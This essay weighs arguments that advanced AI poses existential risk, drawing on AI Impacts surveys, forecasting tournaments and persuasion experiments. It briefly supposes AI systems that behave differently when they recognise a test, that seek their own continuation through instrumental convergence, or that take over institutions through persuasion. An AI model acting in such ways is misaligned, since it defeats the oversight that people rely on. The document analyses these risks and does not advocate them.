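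In 2001 the economist Robin Hanson found that his model of machine intelligence had "Malthusian implications for population and wages". In a Malthusian world, the population grows until each worker earns only enough to survive. If people could copy machine workers cheaply, competition could push wages down towards the cost of running a machine.

The ten-point reply is that both of the list's premises are true, but the same argument could be made about electricity. This objection succeeds against those premises, because they give no reason to expect anything worse than competition has already done. The examples about pesticides and prices do identify something more specific to AI, which is that it can search cheaply and continuously for every remaining advantage. But AI Impacts admits it knows of no case where the outcome is bad enough to be an existential risk.

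AI might also make destructive competition milder. Countries race hardest when they are unsure who will win, so better information about their relative positions could slow an arms race. A LessWrong reader pointed out that AI able to recognise trucks in satellite images would make violations of nuclear treaties easier to detect. The same reader imagined an AI inspector whose design is open to all parties and which reports only violations. Countries could let it into weapons laboratories without revealing military secrets, a problem that human inspectors have never solved. This is a good reply, though the parties would have to want a treaty and be sure that the system in the laboratory was the one whose design they had approved.

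The reader thought that competition in AI itself was unlikely to be intense, because a few very similar companies dominate the field. But a small number of competitors is weak evidence against intense competition, since the nuclear arms race mainly involved two countries.

OpenAI's November 2026 proposal for shared limits on AI is an attempt to escape this kind of trap. A laboratory that holds back alone may lose its place to one that does not, but a common limit would restrain them all. Competition makes Kaplan's objection to the proposed measure especially serious, because laboratories would have a reason to move their efforts into whatever the limit left out, just as the pesticide company looks for harms that nobody can trace.

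### Powerful black boxes

The argument from poor understanding is about how developers make AI, so the objection that it would apply to any powerful technology does not work. Developers start with a random system and repeatedly modify it until it behaves as they want, so they do not know what mechanisms it ends up using. Systems that nobody understands are more likely to have undesired effects, and if the systems are powerful, those effects may be catastrophic.

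Critics reply that this way of working is less unusual than it sounds. Grace, Young and Hart (2024), in *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes*, note that drug development involves much trial and error with little understanding of mechanisms. People have also long improved biological products without knowing how they work. The comparison weakens the claim that AI is unprecedented, but it also strengthens the case for caution. Researchers test new drugs on small groups of volunteers first because they expect that many patients would otherwise die.

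A more fundamental objection in the ten-point reply is that an engineer can build an engine by knowing how the gas behaves as a whole, without knowing what each atom is doing. This distinction is real, since a developer may know a system's behaviour very well from long testing without knowing its mechanism.

However, knowledge of how something behaves is reliable only under conditions like those in which it was tested. A gas in a new engine obeys the same laws as before, and a new patient's body is much like the bodies in the trial. But nobody could fully test how an AI system would behave with great power over the world, since a true test would involve giving it that power. A capable system might also recognise a test and behave differently. Understanding how a system works would help most in these cases.

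Interpretability research tries to provide that understanding. One LessWrong reader wrote in 2024 that it was going fairly well, and that AI systems were "guileless" because they could not access their own internal numbers and so could not hide anything there. The claim about guilelessness is weak, since people hide their intentions without being able to inspect their own neurons. The reader's better argument was that a complex system must be made of modular, reusable parts to work and improve, and that such parts should be comprehensible in some terms.

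*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, asked whether users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. About 61% called this unlikely or very unlikely, and 20% called it likely or very likely. Developers still depend heavily on watching behaviour, as Anthropic does when it checks its agents' actions and transcripts.

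So AI is unusual in the way the argument describes, but the argument gives little indication of how much harm would result. Even the researcher who wrote the ten-point reply agreed that powerful systems would be more dangerous if they stayed entirely inscrutable, "but not by much".

### Large impacts

The any-powerful-technology objection is fatal to the list's argument from the size of AI's impacts, at least as a case for existential risk.

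The argument from large impacts began as a reason to investigate AI. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021) quotes Ngo's version from 2019, in which something likely to change the world a great deal is more likely to be worth influencing, if influencing it is feasible. The researcher Ben Garfinkel had pointed out that the industrial revolution, though enormous, may have been impossible for anyone at the time to steer. Ngo guessed that AI would be easier to steer, because it would develop faster and leave power more concentrated during the change. Ngo's version doesn't require the impact to be bad, since a technology might also deserve attention because it could do enormous good.

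The electricity objection shows what the list's version left out, which is that the size of an impact depends on what one compares it with. Electricity production has a huge impact compared with a world in which it suddenly stopped, yet nobody considers electricity companies an existential risk. The size also depends on how much one counts as a single thing. "AI" is a large bundle of technologies, and any large enough bundle has large effects. AI Impacts suggests that reasoning from size is best at ruling out trivial matters. It can keep people from spending half an hour choosing jam, but is much less help in deciding between work on AI and work on better institutions.

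Forecasters have tried to give "large" a definite meaning. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale from minor inventions to the rise of humans. On average, they gave a 35% chance that it would match electricity, 24% that it would match agriculture and 11% that it would match the rise of humans. Electricity, the level they thought most likely, is also the example critics use to show that large impacts can be safe. The rise of humans is a much worse precedent, but it is frightening because of what happened to other species, which is the second species argument again.

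### Expert opinion

The last argument relies on the judgment of people who have considered AI in particular, so readers cannot dismiss it as applying to any technology. Grace and Young do not say which surveys the two ends of their range, 0.4% and 5%, come from.

The 5% matches AI Impacts' own surveys of AI researchers. One question in the 2023 survey asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 people who received it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The 0.4% probably comes from a 2022 forecasting tournament, whose results Grace and colleagues summarise. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions about the near future, gave a median of 0.38% to extinction from AI by 2100. AI experts gave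 3%, and general experts on existential risk gave 4.75%. The 0.4% and the 5% are therefore answers to different questions, because the tournament figures cover only extinction by 2100, while the survey question included disempowerment and had no deadline.

| Group and date | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
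| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |

The 2026 figures, from the Forecasting Research Institute, are forecasts of catastrophe rather than extinction. A catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity and leave the rest to recover. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI. Some forecasters gave AI a high share because they expected it to be involved in almost any catastrophe, so the figure does not mean that AI would be the main cause of each one.

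How far to trust such numbers depends partly on who answers. Critics suspected that worried researchers were likelier to take AI Impacts' survey. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from October 2025, Grace replies that the invitation did not mention risk, that 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and that about 95% of those who started reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. (Grace wrote that results from a 2024 round were "coming soon".)

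This is a convincing answer to the charge of bias, but it raises another doubt. If people who have barely considered the question give the same median as everyone else, 5% may partly be a polite way to say "unlikely but possible". The effect of wording adds to this doubt. The median was 5% for extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances in general, but 10% when the question specified people's inability to control AI, although the narrower event should not be more probable. The researchers who ran the 2022 tournament found one group whose extinction estimates fell by nearly six orders of magnitude when the question was asked differently. Grace notes that this happened only once, and that someone who meant one in a million would have entered 0% or 1% rather than 5%.

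The LessWrong readers who debated this argument rated it poorly and disagreed about whether AI researchers are the relevant experts. One thought the researchers' record was terrible, because most had dismissed the prospect of human-level AI and their forecasts changed with the wording of the question. The survey supports the point about wording. Researchers gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but the same chance of every occupation being fully automated only by 2116, almost 70 years later for nearly the same achievement. The same reader said that five years earlier one could have argued for a near-consensus against the risk. That fits the surveys less well, since the median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was already 5% in 2016.

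Another reader argued that machine learning researchers know how to build systems, which is different from knowing how future discoveries will affect the world. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* agrees that forecasting takes different skills from research. Professional forecasters have the right skills, but nobody has shown that those skills work for speculative events decades away. Forecasters can also underestimate how fast AI will progress. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. METR measured 3.1 hours for one model before the survey closed.

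A defender of the argument replied that the experts could have agreed that AI was safe but didn't, and that their answers were stronger evidence because most of them were outside the LessWrong community. Grace makes a similar case for the survey. Many people had assumed that nobody who worked in AI was worried, and the answers show that they were wrong, even if the exact percentages are unreliable. Governments also have to act on somebody's guesses when they decide how strictly to regulate AI, and thousands of informed guesses are probably better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge.

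The argument is therefore most useful to people who have not studied the subject, as noted in the ten-point reply. People who have studied it can judge the reasons directly. If they also add the experts' numbers, they may count the same reasons twice, because some of those experts will have reached their views through the other nine arguments.

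## How readers and the American public rated the arguments

In the polls that accompanied Grace and Young's list, readers voted only on whether they found each argument compelling. LessWrong readers voted with the site's comment reaction icons, and one of them was surprised that expert opinion ranked as the least compelling argument, since it looked "obviously good". Apart from the dispute over who the relevant experts are, one reader of the post objected that "experts think this" would not help an alignment researcher decide what mathematics to work on. This objection is about the argument's usefulness, and someone could make it while accepting that the experts are right.

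"Compelling" also left unclear how likely a catastrophe an argument had to show, so two readers who agreed completely about an argument could have voted in opposite ways. A reader of AI Impacts' blog took the polls to be asking whether each argument made an existential catastrophe likely, rather than merely possible, and so often voted no. Yet the expert argument mentions a 5% risk, which wouldn't show that catastrophe is likely. The reader added that most disputes about AI risk are over whether it is below 20% or above 50%. A risk at the low end may deserve hard work, while one at the high end may call for drastic measures soon.

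Some LessWrong readers wanted to answer with numbers. One thought that all ten arguments were cause for concern, but on very different scales. One proposal was to ask what probability of existential catastrophe a person would give after seeing only that argument. This avoids adding up arguments that overlap, but it is hard to answer for anyone who has just read the other nine. Another reader suggested using odds, because the same evidence changes people's probabilities by different amounts depending on where they start. Evidence that doubles the odds moves someone from 50% to about 67%, but someone at 99% only to about 99.5%. The same reader doubted that people could assign odds to such questions at all. Young told readers that they were free to try other formats.

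### Criticisms of the list

One LessWrong reader was worried about AI but thought that none of the ten arguments explained why very well, and cast a vote for "you're not done finding arguments". Asked for the missing reasons, the reader offered several:

- Children's development suggests that an AI system could improve itself, so there may be thresholds beyond which it changes quickly.
- AI might become persuasive enough to take over institutions.
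- Forecasters had not predicted recent progress very well.
- Instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying in existence.

(There was also a technical reason, which the reader redacted.)

Most of these are steps missing from arguments already on the list. Instrumental convergence helps explain why competent agents would seek power, and persuasion is one way people might hand over their decisions. Self-improvement is a more serious omission. The argument from speed covers fast change in general, but none of the arguments covers the possibility that an AI system might cross a threshold and suddenly become much more capable.

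Another reader found the counterarguments "consistently bad", as if Grace and Young had not been talking to good critics. This reader knew of objections that sometimes seemed stronger than the arguments, but found it hard to judge from inside a community devoted to promoting the arguments. Grace and Young's choice of objections matters because the counterarguments had a large effect on what people concluded.

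A reader of the AI Impacts blog complained that at least half of the arguments were extremely poorly defined, and that a classification of risks should at least mention how to reduce each one. The second criticism is fair, because the remedies can conflict, as they do over open-source AI. Another reader doubted that any of the ten risks was existential, but thought that each could do harm, possibly all at once.

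A LessWrong reader who was pessimistic about most efforts to communicate AI risk asked why Grace and Young were testing their message on LessWrong, and whether they had tried it on their intended audience. Another asked which arguments the public and policymakers found most and least concerning. Grace and Young soon had some evidence about the public's views.

### The survey of the American public

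AI Impacts published *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* on 4 September 2024. Grace and Young began the survey because they were curious whether the arguments they found weakest would also fail to convince a wide variety of people. The first results were so confusing that they ran four rounds with about 570 people in total, 500 of them in the main round. Grace calls it a "small and scrappy poll", without careful analysis or error checking.

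They recruited participants through Positly, an online service that finds people for studies. Grace told a reader of AI Impacts' blog that, as far as she could remember, participants only had to be in America. They were therefore much closer to the general public than LessWrong readers are, but they were not a representative sample of Americans.

Each participant first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause humanity "to go extinct or be substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven arguments, said whether they understood it and what they thought of it, and rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5. Afterward they estimated the probability again and could add further thoughts. Ten of the arguments came from the list. The eleventh was a control, introduced like the others as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute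 substantially to music production.

The starting estimates were high, with a mean of 24% and a median of 11%. AI researchers had given a median of 5% to a similar question in 2023. A commenter on AI Impacts' blog doubted that people meant these numbers, arguing that the world would look quite different if the typical person expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction. The estimates may be high partly because "substantially disempowered" covers much milder outcomes than extinction, and participants had to decide for themselves how mild an outcome counted.

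How people entered their answers also strongly affected the results. Some typed a number into a text box, some moved a slider, and some chose from buttons that showed ranges such as 5–25%. AI Impacts found that people gave substantially lower starting estimates with the buttons. Young thinks, and Grace agrees, that buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers more noticeable and more socially acceptable. Slider users changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice without remembering it, so some of these changes were probably imprecise clicking. Surprisingly, button users changed their answers about as often as people who typed, even though a small change of mind would usually leave someone within the same range.

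### Showing the counterarguments

In the first round, people were much more likely to lower their estimates than to raise them, often while rating the argument as fairly compelling. Grace and Young came to suspect that the counterarguments printed below the arguments were responsible. Of the 40 people who saw counterarguments, 21 lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 left them unchanged. If the 28 people who changed their estimates had been equally likely to raise or lower them, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one in 80 surveys.

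Grace and Young then removed the counterarguments, and the estimates went up overall. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% gave the same answer. The average rise was about 1.3% for the ten real arguments. To calculate it, AI Impacts converted each button's range to a single number using something like the geometric mean, which for 5–25% is about 11%.

This rise is small and could be due to chance. Of the 500 people, 100 (20%) raised their estimates and 75 (15%) lowered them. If those 175 people had been equally likely to raise or lower their estimates, a gap at least that large in either direction would still appear about one time in fifteen. The effect of the counterarguments is clearer, even though far fewer people saw them. Nearly the same share of people raised their estimates with counterarguments (7 of 40, or about 18%) as without them (20%),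 but a much larger share lowered theirs and a smaller share left them unchanged. These results come from separate rounds, however, so something else may also have differed.

One commenter found it embarrassing "as a human" that counterarguments could reverse the result so dramatically. It is less embarrassing if people had never heard the objections, since a good new objection is a reason to worry less. But the format also put the sceptics' objections last. The commenter suggested following each counterargument with a response, both in future surveys and on the wiki. That might reverse the result again, but the commenter hoped it would cancel the effect of merely seeing an objection and leave the effect of the argument itself.

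In the published list, the counterarguments also come last and have no replies. If readers respond as the 40 participants did, the list may leave them less worried about AI than before they read it.

### Which arguments did best

AI Impacts ranked the arguments by how they changed people's estimates. Human non-alignment, catastrophic tools and loss of control via speed did best. Grace describes these as arguments about normal human processes getting out of hand. The three arguments about bad new agents (second species, competent non-aligned agents and loss of control via inferiority) came next. Powerful black boxes, large impacts, multi-agent dynamics and the control argument did worse, roughly as Grace and Young had expected, and expert opinion did worst.

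The order differs from the one a critic might choose. A critic could object that human non-alignment and catastrophic tools would apply to any powerful technology, yet these arguments did better than those about AI systems with goals of their own. Loss of control via speed was one of the arguments Young had struggled to find a proponent for. Respondents may find it easier to imagine people misusing a machine, or failing to keep up with one, than a machine competing with people.

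But the sample is too small to support a firm ranking. If the 500 people in the main round were divided equally among the eleven arguments, about 45 people read each one. At the average rates, about nine of them would raise their estimates and seven would lower them. If an argument had no effect and those 16 people moved up or down at random, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4, in either direction, would still happen about one time in 13. With eleven arguments, chance alone would produce nearly one such split on average. Grouping the arguments gives larger samples, but Grace described the groups after seeing the results, so the pattern is better treated as a hypothesis for another survey to test.

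Respondents also rated how compelling the arguments were, but these ratings are even harder to use. Every argument, including the control, had a mean between 2 and 3 out of 5. The control had the third-highest rating, although it was third worst at raising people's estimates. Grace took this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell an argument from random noise. A LessWrong reader was more charitable and thought the control was a pretty good argument that AI will contribute to music production. People may have rated how well it supported that claim and ignored the sentence describing it as an argument about a threat to humanity.

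A high rating did not show that an argument had made people more worried about AI. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. The reader polls also used the word "compelling", without a follow-up question about what people meant by it. LessWrong readers probably understood the arguments better than most of the public, but their votes are just as ambiguous.

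Expert opinion may also have been more persuasive than its last place suggests. The version of the argument on AI Impacts' wiki gives 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to catastrophe, and commenters quoted the same figure from the survey. The median participant started at 11%, so trusting the experts would have meant moving down towards 5%, which AI Impacts' ranking would have counted as a failure of the argument. People who started below 5% should have moved up if they found the experts persuasive. Anyone can check this in AI Impacts' public data, although very few people in a group of about 45 would have started that low.

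The argument from expert opinion therefore probably came last on LessWrong for a different reason. Many members of the public may have lowered their estimates because they relied on the experts, whereas LessWrong readers objected to doing so.

### Other experiments

A much larger experiment from 2016 supports the doubts about ranking. In Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, the blogger Scott Alexander reports asking more than 3,000 of his readers to read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their birth date. Four were about AI risk, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether people live in a simulation. The readers' concern about AI risk rose by an average of half a point on a ten-point scale. The AI essays did significantly better than the placebo, but the differences among the four were not significant. Each essay had roughly 700 readers, compared with 45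 for each argument in the AI Impacts survey. Since the larger groups showed no significant differences among four full-length essays, it is not surprising that the smaller groups give an unreliable ranking of arguments a few lines long.

Alexander also surveyed participants a month later and found that about two-thirds of the effect remained. A commenter on Slate Star Codex pointed out that only 2,347 of the 3,627 original participants took the second survey, and wondered whether people who disliked the topic had dropped out. That could make the effect look more durable than it was, but it cannot explain the original rise, which Alexander measured on the day people read the essays. Another commenter suspected that readers were being polite to a blogger they liked, since they could usually tell whether they had the placebo. Alexander replied that some people had complained they didn't see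 what their essay had to do with AI risk. Grace and Young's participants were strangers with less reason to please them, which may partly explain why their survey found such a small change.

Experts changed their views less. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or professional experience in machine learning, about two-thirds of them academic researchers. Participants rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts. Three were warnings by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance.

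Field takes this as a sign that experts have settled worldviews, in which AI is either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. Those worldviews may well exist, but the experiment is weak evidence that reading cannot change them. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Alexander found. Field also found that 63% of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and that the experts who knew least about such ideas tended to be the least worried. Ignorance may make people complacent, but worried people probably also read more about the subject. Alexander found a similar pattern among his readers and preferred the second explanation.

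The largest shift upwards came from a live event. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the case that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, helping him explain the case and raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Of the 89 people whose answers from before and after the event could be matched, 33% chose a higher range for the probability of catastrophe afterwards and 7% chose a lower one. The mean probability rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

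| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers moved most, as one would expect if the arguments themselves had an effect, since the others had heard them before. In Alexander's experiment, too, people with little familiarity moved more, by 0.8 points compared with an average of 0.5, although he did not think the difference meant much. The fall among the Harvard experts comes from just two people.

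The audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and their median estimate was already around 50% before Soares spoke. Kestin and Soares also asked them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their estimates. Nobody heard a placebo talk, so there is no way to tell how much of the change was politeness towards the speaker.

Still, the Harvard audience heard objections together with replies, much as the commenter on the AI Impacts survey had proposed. Its estimates rose, whereas estimates fell among the 40 people who read objections without replies. The audiences and formats were too different to show whether the replies caused this, but an experiment could test it by giving similar people the same argument and objections and randomly choosing who also sees the replies.
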